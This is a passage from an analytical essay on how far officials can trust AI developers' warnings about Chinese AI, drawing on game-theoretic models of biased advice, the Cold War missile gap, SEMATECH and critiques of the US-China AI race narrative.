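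The model assumes that the official knows the developer's bias, which is doubtful for AI. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 and for light regulation in 2025, so a senator could reasonably have been unsure even which way OpenAI was biased. The model also assumes that the developer knows the truth. That is reasonable for claims about the developer's own AI systems, but much less so for claims about a laboratory in Hangzhou.

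### A developer that always wants more

The developer in the example wants only a little more support than the official wants to give. If it wanted as much support as possible regardless of the threat, it would always send the message that brought the most support, and the official would learn nothing about the size of the threat.

A developer with a stake in policy could still give useful advice about which of two threats is worse. Wolitzky illustrates this with a seller who has two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. Each good is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer. Without advice, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2. If the seller says which is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and is more likely to buy it. The seller has no reason to lie, because it earns the same from either sale.

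Similarly, a developer that wants more government testing might honestly tell officials whether hacking or biological weapons deserve more attention, but only if it doesn't care which threat they choose. A company that also sells cybersecurity services would have a reason to pick hacking, and Wolitzky warns that even small preferences like this might invalidate the result.

### Officials who take reports at face value

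Now suppose the official in the first example believes every report. The developer adds 0.1 to the true number and gets exactly the policy it wants, which is always 0.1 too high. (If reports can't exceed 1, the excess shrinks for threats above 0.9.)

This official makes smaller mistakes on average than the skeptical one. The squared gap between policy and the threat, averaged over all possible threats, is a common measure of error. It is 0.01 for the believer and about 0.031 for the skeptic. The skeptic's errors cancel out on average, but they are often larger than the believer's, which are small and always in the same direction.

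Simply trusting the developer can be the better choice for an official when the developer's bias is small. But believing every report amounts to letting the developer set policy, and the resulting error grows with the square of the bias. Once the bias passes about 0.29, the official would do better to ignore the developer completely. Officials who can't measure the bias don't know whether it is above or below that level.

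Real people seem to fall between the believer and the skeptic. In a laboratory experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers only partly discounted biased recommendations, and most advisers were somewhat reluctant to lie. If an official removed half of the developer's exaggeration, policy would be 0.05 too high. Telling people about an adviser's incentives can improve communication, but the advice may still be biased.

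### Evidence that officials can check

The result changes when officials can check the evidence, because the developer can then hide facts but can't invent them. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modeled a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. He suggested that the same kind of model could describe a company trying to influence a regulator.

Suppose a developer has tested a Chinese model and wants officials to believe it is as dangerous as possible. On a danger scale from 0 to 1, a developer with a result of 0.9 publishes it. Officials who hear nothing then assume the result was lower. A developer with a result of 0.8 now wants to publish too, so that officials don't confuse its result with much lower ones. The same reasoning applies at 0.7 and all the way down the scale. Officials end up treating silence as a sign of the lowest possible result, and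 the developer does best by disclosing everything.

Milgrom's argument holds only if officials notice when something is missing. Anthropic's March 2025 submission, for example, didn't compare R1's answers about biological weapons with those of downloadable American models. An official following Milgrom's reasoning would assume that including the comparison would have weakened Anthropic's case.

That might be unfair, because Anthropic may never have made the comparison. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) uses this possibility to explain why managers withhold some information from shareholders even when disclosing it wouldn't hurt the business. Shareholders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so they are less suspicious of silence.

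Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has run the test, and that every result from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The developer will publish results above about 0.41 and hide the rest. Officials who hear nothing will put the expected danger at about 0.41, so a developer with a lower result prefers to keep quiet. If the chance that it has run the test rises to 90%, the cutoff falls to about 0.24. A rule requiring developers to run certain tests would therefore make their silence more informative, even if they could still keep the results private.

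Officials also have limited time. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman will present the most favorable ones. Suppose a developer has ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and shows officials the best three. Over many such cases, the best three average about 0.82, while all ten average 0.5. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. An official who treats the three as typical will greatly overestimate the average. A testing body avoids the problem if it chooses its tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

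Running independent tests costs money, so officials may prefer to rely on developers. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, studied this choice for politicians. Lobbyists have little reason to be truthful if nobody ever verifies their claims, so politicians can save effort by trusting them only if they sometimes check those claims. A 1997 comment with the same title found that lobbying doesn't always fully replace such checks. For AI, this suggests that a government testing office can improve briefings it never investigates, as long as developers think it might investigate them.

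### Claims that cost something to make

Some claims can't be checked but are expensive to make. In a 1992 model by the economists Potters and van Winden, an interest group decides whether to pay for lobbying, and the policymaker draws conclusions from its decision to pay.

For example, suppose a developer gains 3 from convincing officials of a danger if the danger is real, because a disaster would hurt the company too, and 1 if it isn't. If giving a warning reduces the developer's payoff by 2, only a developer that knows of a real danger will give one, so officials can believe it. If the reduction is 0.5, the developer will give the warning either way and officials learn nothing. If it is 4, the developer will keep quiet even about a real danger. For warnings to inform officials, the reduction must be larger than the developer's gain from a false warning but smaller than its gain from a true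 one.

Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that when officials already lean toward what the developer wants and lobbying costs are intermediate, another possible outcome is that lobbying reveals only part of the truth. In that outcome, a group with a real danger to report sometimes pays to lobby and sometimes doesn't, so its silence doesn't prove that there is no danger.

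Lobbying spending is a poor signal by this standard. OpenAI's lobbying bill is tiny compared with the tax credit it wanted, and a company in that position would pay it whether or not its claims about security were true.

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos did it far more harm, through lost sales and the risk of restrictions like those that followed in June, though publicity about a model too dangerous to sell may have offset some of that harm. If Anthropic also lacked the computing power to serve more customers, it lost fewer sales by holding the model back than it seemed to.

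### Advice from rivals

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both experts know the truth, and the second speaks after hearing the first. The benefit of adding the second expert depends on whether the two are biased in opposite directions.

Suppose a chip seller wants weaker export controls than the official does, and a developer wants controls 0.1 stronger than the official does. The chip seller names a number first, and the official acts on it unless the developer names one at least 0.2 higher. In that case, the official acts on the developer's number.

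Suppose the true threat is 0.5 and the developer wants policy set at 0.6. If the chip seller truthfully reports 0.5, the developer gains nothing by replying with 0.7, because 0.7 is just as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. If the chip seller instead reports 0.45, the developer replies with 0.65, which is much closer to 0.6. Policy then ends up at 0.65 rather than 0.5, so the chip seller, which hoped to lower it, would have done better to tell the truth.

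This works for every threat below 0.8. Above that, the developer's counteroffer would have to exceed 1, the top of the scale, and the official learns only that the threat is between 0.8 and 1. That is still a big improvement over a single developer:

| Source of advice, with a developer bias of 0.1 | Average error in policy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 0.083 |
| One developer and a skeptical official | None | 0.031 |
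| One developer and an official who believes every report | 0.1 too high | 0.010 |
| A developer and an expert with the opposite bias | None | Under 0.001 |

In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), letting the experts rebut each other in a longer debate can reveal the truth completely.

When two experts are biased in the same direction, officials do best to consult only the less biased one, even if the two disagree about how far policy should go. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked in 2025 for AI training on copyrighted work to count as fair use. Because the companies shared a bias, officials could learn little from their agreement about whether America would lose the AI race without it.

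This conclusion is too strong for claims based on a company's own records, because the model assumes both experts know exactly the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported distillation of their own models, so the second report gave officials new information even though both companies wanted Chinese developers stopped.

The closest real case of opposed experts is the dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over the H20 chip. They argued in public, so each could reply to the other, but they didn't converge on an answer as the experts in the model do. This may be because both had strong views. Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if its bias is at least half the length of the scale, and two extremists reveal nothing, together or separately. It may also be because Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed about how China would respond, which neither could know for certain.

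Closed briefings prevent experts from replying to each other. They can have one small advantage, because experts who don't know about each other can't adjust their advice to what the others say. In Krishna and Morgan's example with two experts of similar bias, the squared error is 0.0083 when using only the better expert and 0.0081 when combining their separate reports. But this advantage depends on the experts not knowing about each other, and AI companies surely assume that officials are talking to their competitors.

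People in experiments also learn less from competing experts than theory allows. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested a setting where the listener could in theory learn everything. Senders exaggerated, and listeners relied on various rules of thumb and usually got only part of the information.

### Lobbying as help for allies

All of these models assume that lobbyists are trying to change an official's beliefs. But Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, talk less often to undecided ones and avoid opponents. If they were trying to change minds, they would concentrate on the undecided.

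Vote buying doesn't explain the pattern either. Hall and Deardorff cite a study in which farm groups appeared to win votes on a 1985 bill by giving only $180 more, an implausibly low price for a vote. Many think tanks also get plenty of access to legislators without giving them money.

In one model, members of Congress are short of time and staff, so they can work seriously on only a few of the many subjects they care about. Suppose a hearing on Chinese AI would take 40 hours of staff time to prepare, and a developer supplies research that saves 20. A member can then hold a hearing that would otherwise have had to wait, even though the research hasn't changed their views.

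OpenAI's February 2026 letter about distillation fits this account well, because it gave newer evidence to a House committee that already suspected DeepSeek. The account may apply less well to the White House, which can call on the intelligence agencies, though even there few people know how to test a frontier AI model.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade, but think this is fairly uncommon. If they are right, checking whether briefings changed officials' minds would miss much of what the briefings do. Officials who already believe in a race with China might act on that belief more often because developers do some of the work for them, and that would still count as amplification.

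### From a mistaken belief to a faster race

A simple model shows how one state's mistaken belief could speed up both sides. Suppose America and China each put a baseline level of effort into AI, plus k times the effort they think the other is making. If k is 0.5, a state that thinks its rival is doing 10 units more will do 5 units more itself.

Now let America overestimate China's effort by an amount d. At first America raises its own effort by kd. China sees this and adds k times that increase, or k²d. America responds to China's increase with another k³d, and so on. Once both have adjusted, the total increases are

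America: kd / (1 − k²)

China: k²d / (1 − k²)

With k = 0.5 and d = 0.1, America's effort rises by 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.067, and China's by 0.025 / 0.75, or about 0.033. China therefore accounts for a third of the eventual increase in total effort, although it made no mistake. The increases grow much larger as k approaches 1. At k = 0.9, the same mistake raises American effort by about 0.47.

If the "threat" in the earlier example is China's effort, the trusting official would make an error of 0.1. The skeptical official makes no error on average, so the effects of individual errors would cancel out over many decisions. But a government may choose its AI strategy only once or twice. If the developer said "high" when the threat was really 0.35, the skeptical official's estimate would be 0.3 too high and America's effort would rise by 0.2.

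If k is negative, each state does less when it thinks the other is doing more. With k = −0.5, America's overestimate lowers American effort by about 0.067, while Chinese effort still rises by about 0.033 because China responds to America doing less. A negative k could arise if a state can cheaply copy its rival's advances, as distillation partly allows, or if it gives up on a race it expects to lose.

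The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured k for AI. The model also assumes that both countries react equally strongly, which is doubtful. Anthropic has argued that China is determined to become self-reliant whatever America does. If so, China's k is close to zero, and America's effort rises by only 0.05 while China's stays the same. Private companies do most American AI work, and they might build nearly as much even if the government were less worried about China.

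The assumption that America never corrects its mistake is also questionable. Independent tests might reveal the mistake within months, and America's effort could then fall, though not to its original level if it had already built the data centers.

Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* studies a more detailed version in which a third party sets off the reaction on purpose. Two leaders each choose a hawkish or a peaceful action, and neither knows how averse the other is to being hawkish. The third party is a known hawk who understands the first leader's position and can make a public statement. The statement can work even though everyone knows what the hawk wants. It makes the second leader more likely to expect aggression and prepare for it, which gives the first leader a reason to be aggressive as well. Both leaders end up worse off than they would be without the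 hawk.

Skepticism about the speaker's motives therefore protects leaders less than it did in Crawford and Sobel's model, because each leader has to worry about how the other will react. The hawk succeeds only if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other (a positive k). Private messages wouldn't help the hawk, since the effect depends on the second leader hearing them. A chief executive's public testimony about beating China could set off this reaction in Beijing, but a closed briefing could do so only if Beijing learned of it.

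## Earlier security warnings from interested parties

In two American cases from the Cold War, advisers with a stake in how serious a threat appeared were partly guessing at its size, which economists' models usually assume an adviser knows. In the late 1950s, Air Force officers, a missile company executive and Democratic senators warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, a shortfall that became known as the missile gap. In the 1980s, American chip makers warned that Japanese competition would leave the military dependent on foreign suppliers. The chip case more closely resembles AI because private companies argued for a subsidy partly on security grounds.

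### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a version of its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On November 7 a panel of outside experts presented a secret report to the National Security Council. The council had authorized a study of fallout shelters and civil defense, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but the panel went well beyond that. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), better known as the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, warned that by 1959 American bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters, at a time when the whole military budget was about $40 billion a year.

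Some panel members had ties to organizations that stood to gain. Rowan Gaither chaired the board of RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Robert Sprague, who took over the panel when Gaither fell ill, ran an electronics company with military customers.

The government's own forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA director issued after consulting the military's intelligence services. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed them in 1968. The CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes the main figures. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives the Air Force forecast and the later count. The Office of the Historian has published the estimate for 1964.

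| Source | Date the figure refers to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| National estimate, December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Possibly 500 |
| Air Force intelligence chief | Mid-1960 | 50 |
| National estimate, February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later count | Mid-1960 | 4, at Plesetsk in northern Russia |
| Later national estimate | Mid-1964 | 205 to 235 |

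The Soviet Union never deployed more than those four first-generation missiles at Plesetsk. If they were the whole force, the forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Soviet Union reached the predicted level about three years later than forecast, almost entirely with a newer generation of missiles.

American analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about deployment. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, admitted in a February 1961 draft that the evidence on missile numbers was "fragmentary and equivocal". His staff would have preferred to give no figure, but defense planners needed one. The analysts reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites didn't prove there were none, because the country was huge and secretive. They then assumed Moscow would build about as many missiles as it could. Stoertz concluded that Soviet leaders had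 decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the clumsy early missiles and wait for better ones.

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as American analysts and forecast Soviet ICBM numbers more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The evidence therefore did not require forecasts as high as the American ones.

### Who gained from the high numbers

The Air Force ran both the bombers and the American ICBM program, and its intelligence officers often argued in formal dissents that the national estimates were too low. Army officers, whose service competed for the same budget, often argued that the estimates were too high. The Army was closer to the truth, but its figures suited its interests just as well as the Air Force's did. In the models of opposed experts, two biased advisers can lead an official to the right answer because both know it, but in this case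 neither service knew it.

Warnings also came from the missile industry. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a vice president of Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet missile program. Lanphier had been Symington's aide, and Symington, a former Air Force secretary, took the complaint to the CIA's director and to Eisenhower. The CIA also consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, some of them from industry. Those from industry may have given honest advice, but few outsiders knew enough to question it.

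Democrats also benefited from the high estimates. In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate that the most dangerous years of the missile gap would be 1960 to 1964, and he used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed him on the differing estimates in July 1960, according to Military Wiki. Kennedy may well have believed his warnings, since the official forecast was still 140 to 200 launchers.

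Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large numbers of missile sites, but he couldn't publish the pictures without revealing the flights. The first useful photographs from Corona, a secret spy satellite, arrived in August 1960. In January 1961 Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy looked through Corona photographs for the large Soviet launchers and found none. The September estimate cut the official figure by about 90 percent.

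The spending didn't fall when the estimate did. Eisenhower had rejected most of the Gaither panel's program but put more money into missiles. In March 1961, after McNamara had seen the photographs, Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programs. The United States eventually built a force of 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. A separate argument for both weapons was that they were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on runways. The Gaither panel had been right that the bombers were vulnerable, even though the Soviet Union couldn't yet exploit that weakness.

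### Japanese chips and the Pentagon

By 1986 American companies that sold chips to other firms had under 5% of the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. About a decade earlier they had held nearly 100%, and they lost it mostly because of Japanese competition. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, called the loss a threat to national security.

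The task force argued that American forces relied on superior weapons, which relied on electronics, which in turn relied on advanced chips. It reasoned that only companies that mass-produced chips for the commercial market could stay in the lead, and that Japan was taking that market, so the military would soon depend on foreign technology. The task force conceded that this dependence was still modest. Its forecast depended heavily on the assumption that production of other chips would follow DRAMs abroad.

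The task force asked the Pentagon for about $200 million a year for five years to support a manufacturing research institute that the industry would set up. Norman Augustine, president of the defense contractor Martin Marietta, chaired it. His advisers included executives from Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM and AT&T, and all five companies later joined the resulting consortium, SEMATECH. The Pentagon had wanted advice from people who made chips every day. In the memo setting up the task force, it stated that the study did not involve "particular matters" under the federal conflict-of-interest law.

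One of the advisers was Robert Noyce, Intel's vice chairman. On March 3, 1987, he testified for the Semiconductor Industry Association at the same hearing as Augustine, as the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987) records. Noyce later became SEMATECH's chief executive, but he got the job "almost by default" after nobody else could be found, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

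The industry already knew how to win help from Washington. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes how chip makers organized in 1977 and gained the support of both California senators. In 1986 they secured an agreement with Japan against selling chips below cost. According to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Reagan administration at first opposed a joint research consortium, but Congress authorized up to $100 million a year, half of what the task force had wanted. The Pentagon released the first $100 million to the consortium's 14 member companies in May 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech*, 1988).

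Before deciding, Congress asked its budget office to examine the proposal. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, found that American companies had lost ground mainly in memory chips and kept their advantages in most others. The military's demand for imported chips was only 0.1% of world output, so the Pentagon could have stockpiled them or built its own factory. Webre thought either option would cost more than SEMATECH without preserving the skills needed for future chips. The security argument was therefore about keeping expertise in America, and he expected the consortium to help the economy more than defense.

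Officials also came to describe SEMATECH that way. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH reviewed the consortium's work in 1989, and its *A Report to Congress* called SEMATECH a partnership to promote "national commercial objectives".

### Whether SEMATECH worked

American chip makers regained market share in the following years, and some SEMATECH members were very satisfied. Intel believed its contributions of about $17 million a year had saved it $200 million to $300 million. But three companies had left by early 1993, and only half the members said they were breaking even or seeing a return, according to Tech Monitor. SEMATECH also put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of chip-printing machines that closed anyway, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, which otherwise assesses SEMATECH favorably.

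Two teams of economists disagreed about what the subsidy achieved. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members with other companies and estimated that SEMATECH led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that members were sharing research they would otherwise have duplicated. They argued that companies would have every reason to do this without government help, because it saves them money. A subsidy would be easier to defend if it had produced useful research that no company would fund itself because competitors could copy the results.

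In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious errors in that study, including two sets of results with their labels swapped. Many of the 71 companies in the sample didn't make chips, and only six had ever belonged to SEMATECH. With more companies and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still found signs that members had cut research, but the estimates were very uncertain. They also argued that such a cut wouldn't show the subsidy was unjustified, because research can benefit society by more than a company earns from it.

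Their most persuasive evidence is that members contributed more to SEMATECH after federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, which followed a decision by SEMATECH's board to stop taking it. Members evidently found SEMATECH worth the money. The increase also suggests that they no longer needed the subsidy by then, although they might not have started without it.

It is also hard to tell whether the danger was real. The task force had warned that weapons designers in the 1990s might have to choose between foreign chips and second-best ones. Instead, according to the Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy*, Japan largely missed the fastest-growing parts of the market and lost business to Korean and Taiwanese companies. The warning could still have been sound, because SEMATECH may have helped prevent the decline. But American companies already led in designing microprocessors in 1987,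 before SEMATECH had spent anything, and other chips never followed DRAMs to Japan as the task force had expected.

The most advanced chip production eventually left the United States, mainly for Taiwan, and in 2022 Congress approved $52 billion to bring some of it back. The task force was right that America could lose this kind of manufacturing, but wrong about when it would leave and where it would go.

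### Why debate doesn't always correct exaggeration

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. The term doesn't cover honest mistakes. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the old missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", which would clear the analysts of threat inflation. But the agency is judging its own work, and the better British forecasts are evidence against its conclusion.

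*Myths of Empire* (Jack Snyder, 1991) argues that great powers so often expand until they damage themselves because narrow interest groups form coalitions and trade support. Each group backs the others' programs and the threat claims used to justify them, so the country ends up doing more than any one group wanted. In Germany before the First World War, the navy and heavy industry got battleships, which alarmed Britain, while landowners got grain tariffs, which angered Russia. The burden fell on the public but was spread too thinly for most people to organize against it.

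SEMATECH fits part of this account. Chip makers wanted money and the Pentagon wanted secure suppliers. Large computer makers, which might have objected to favors for the chip industry, were members themselves. When the 1986 trade agreement raised chip prices, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, both SEMATECH members, helped form a group to oppose it, and negotiators dropped the pricing provisions in 1991. By comparison, nobody organized on behalf of the taxpayers who funded SEMATECH. The missile gap fits Snyder's account less well, because the Army and the Air Force openly contradicted each other's estimates.

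In a democracy, the press, independent experts and the opposition should expose false claims about a threat. In a 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq War, Chaim Kaufmann argued that they failed to do so in 2002 and 2003, largely because the executive controlled the intelligence and could release only what helped its case. He added that presidents have more authority than their critics on foreign policy, and that the attacks of September 11 had made the public more willing to believe the worst.

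Secrecy kept the exaggerated missile gap from being corrected, even though President Eisenhower doubted it. His critics had the frightening forecasts but not the photographs available to him. Kaufmann's point about control of information therefore applies even when the executive isn't exaggerating. Developers and government agencies each control some of the information about AI, so either can keep a correction from the public.

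### A warning that proved right

Researchers who study threat inflation usually choose cases in which they already know someone exaggerated. If interested parties issue 100 warnings and ten become notorious for being wrong, studying those ten can show how exaggeration spreads, but not how often it happens. A fairer test would record warnings as people make them and check all of them years later.

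Some warnings from interested parties hold up well. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American cybersecurity company, accused a Chinese army unit in Shanghai of stealing data from at least 141 organizations. Mandiant stood to gain customers if people believed it. But it published more than 3,000 technical details, including internet domains the hackers had used, which other specialists could compare with their own records. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers from the same unit with hacking American companies. The officers never stood trial, so no court tested the evidence, but the investigators who gathered it weren't selling anything.

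Anthropic's 2026 accusation that three Chinese companies had distilled its models gave other specialists much less to check.

### Collecting evidence independently

Both cases support paying for evidence that doesn't come from the interested parties. Corona settled the missile question because the government owned the satellite and could count launchers without relying on the Air Force or Convair. Air Force officers continued to argue for higher estimates after 1961, but by then other officials could compare their figures with photographs.

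Webre's report was far cheaper and arrived before Congress committed any money. It told members that the subsidy would mainly buy manufacturing expertise, not protection from an imminent shortage of military chips. The report was not meant to stop the subsidy, which went ahead.

Independent evidence about AI is in some ways harder to collect than evidence about missiles. Missile launchers are large and stay in place for years, so satellites can photograph them. Satellites can also photograph data centers, but not the models running inside. Testing released Chinese models also provides little evidence about the next ones. Several generations of AI models can appear in the nearly four years it took to get from the Gaither Report to the September 1961 estimate.

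Acting on a mistaken warning may also cost the government more today. Congress capped the government's contribution to SEMATECH, and SEMATECH's members matched it. The tax credit for AI data centers that OpenAI requested in 2025 would cost more with every data center companies built.

Officials are, however, better placed to check many of the most important AI claims than they were to check missile claims in 1957, because these AI claims concern models that American companies own and could open to government testers. The missile claims that were hardest to check concerned weapons hidden inside a hostile country, and officials needed spy planes and satellites to verify them.

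## Whether developers' warnings strengthen the race narrative in government

Officials can test a developer's claims about its own model, but the claim that America is in a race with China is harder to test. A race requires both sides to be trying to win, and Chinese leaders discuss their aims mostly in private. Critics of the AI companies argue that Americans, lacking good evidence of those aims, have adopted an account of them that suits the companies.

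Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the global risks of AI, set out the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his claim that the US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The critics' argument has four premises:

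1. Americans largely invented the strong version of the race narrative, in which the first country to build superhuman AI gains lasting power over all the others.
2. The people promoting it stand to gain money, influence or lighter regulation.
3. The US government has adopted it.
4. A government that believes it will weaken its own safety rules and give China a reason to start racing.

The strong version of the race narrative depends on a chain of predictions that Amadori and colleagues describe. AI systems would take over AI research, so a country with a small lead would pull steadily further ahead. It would then use its better AI to develop weapons and cyberattacks that could disarm its rivals cheaply. If these predictions are right, a country six months behind could be permanently defeated, whereas in ordinary competition it would lose some sales and some military advantage.

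Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a decisive lead may become possible. But he argues that China isn't visibly trying to get one, and that the real race to build systems that could provide it is mainly between American companies.

Much of the later criticism draws on his work. He co-wrote the research behind *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that "US-associated actors" built almost all of the race narrative. Because the article and the paper both draw on his work, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

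### Where the talk of a race came from

The race narrative and the criticism of it are both older than Anthropic, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which described AI as a new focus of international competition. American technology and defense circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer. That September Vladimir Putin said the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 that view was "commonplace in global capitals", according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), which argued that talk of an arms race misjudged the dangers of AI and added new ones.

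OpenAI used the race narrative as early as 2017, when Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

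The National Security Commission on AI wrote the first long official statement of the race narrative. Congress created the commission in 2018, partly to ask how America could keep its technological advantage, so lawmakers were already thinking in those terms. In 2021 the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". But Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial AI providers, which would have helped several members' employers. Its report is good evidence that race language predates DeepSeek's R1, but not of what officials believed before they heard from industry.

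In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was speaking at an event run by another organization Schmidt had founded. The first broad controls on chip sales to China followed in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Tarun Chhabra, who now makes Anthropic's case for export controls, was one of the officials behind the first controls, according to a WIRED report that Transformer cites. He already held his views on chips when he moved from the White House to the company. He had earlier worked at CSET, a Georgetown research center whose main funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million and has close ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The people who believed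 in the race moved between foundations, think tanks, companies and government, which makes it hard to say who persuaded whom.

Other writers hold companies less responsible for the race narrative. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing and traces the narrative largely to state actors and policy pundits who saw AI as vital to security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how people in policy circles who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China. Neither account rules out private influence by developers, which published documents would rarely record.

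The government already largely accepted the race narrative by the time R1 appeared. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with senior Biden officials had returned to the subject of China. President Trump issued his order calling for "global AI dominance" on January 23, three days after R1's release but before the market panic over it. OpenAI quoted the order at the start of its submission seven weeks later.

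### Creating a belief, echoing it and adding evidence

In his 2017 pitch, Altman tried to persuade officials of something they might not have believed. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI mostly repeated a belief that officials had already announced. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found a reference to China in every policy proposal.

Companies can still strengthen an official's belief in a race by repeating it back. Suppose an official thinks there is a race, says so publicly, and then hears the same from five companies that want the official's help. If the official treats these as five independent confirmations, the belief grows stronger even though nobody has added any evidence.

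In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic presented evidence from their own records that Chinese companies were distilling their models, and a White House memo in April made a similar claim. This is the clearest case of developers giving officials new information to act on.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 to see whether senators repeated companies' ideas. Leach concluded that industry witnesses tied lightly regulated AI to American values and that senators then took up the idea.

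The quotations don't establish that order. Senator Chris Coons said at the first hearing that he worried China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values. The two clearest industry statements about China or the American lead that Leach quotes came later, from an Nvidia executive at the third hearing and the head of DeepMedia at the fifth. Leach also didn't count how often each group raised the subject or compare these hearings with ones that had no industry witnesses.

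The study also found that senators often repeated companies' claims without the caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If officials treat claims about China the same way, they could turn a developer's statement that a rival may be catching up into a claim that it is.

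Leaders can also pick up developers' vocabulary quickly. After meeting the heads of AI companies in 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat from "superintelligent" AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). He responded by holding an international summit on AI safety, which China attended at his invitation. Developers had apparently helped persuade a government that AI was extremely powerful without leading it to join a race.

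### What China seems to want

The critics' best evidence is China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, which doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an aging population. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state program to build AGI would probably need to.

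China's behavior also fits poorly with the strong race narrative. Its leading developers let anyone, including Americans, download many of their best models, which a government seeking a decisive lead would surely want to keep secret. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, even though the chips would have given them more computing power immediately. That would be a strange choice if Beijing expected the race to end in two years, but a reasonable one if it was building its own chip industry over a decade.

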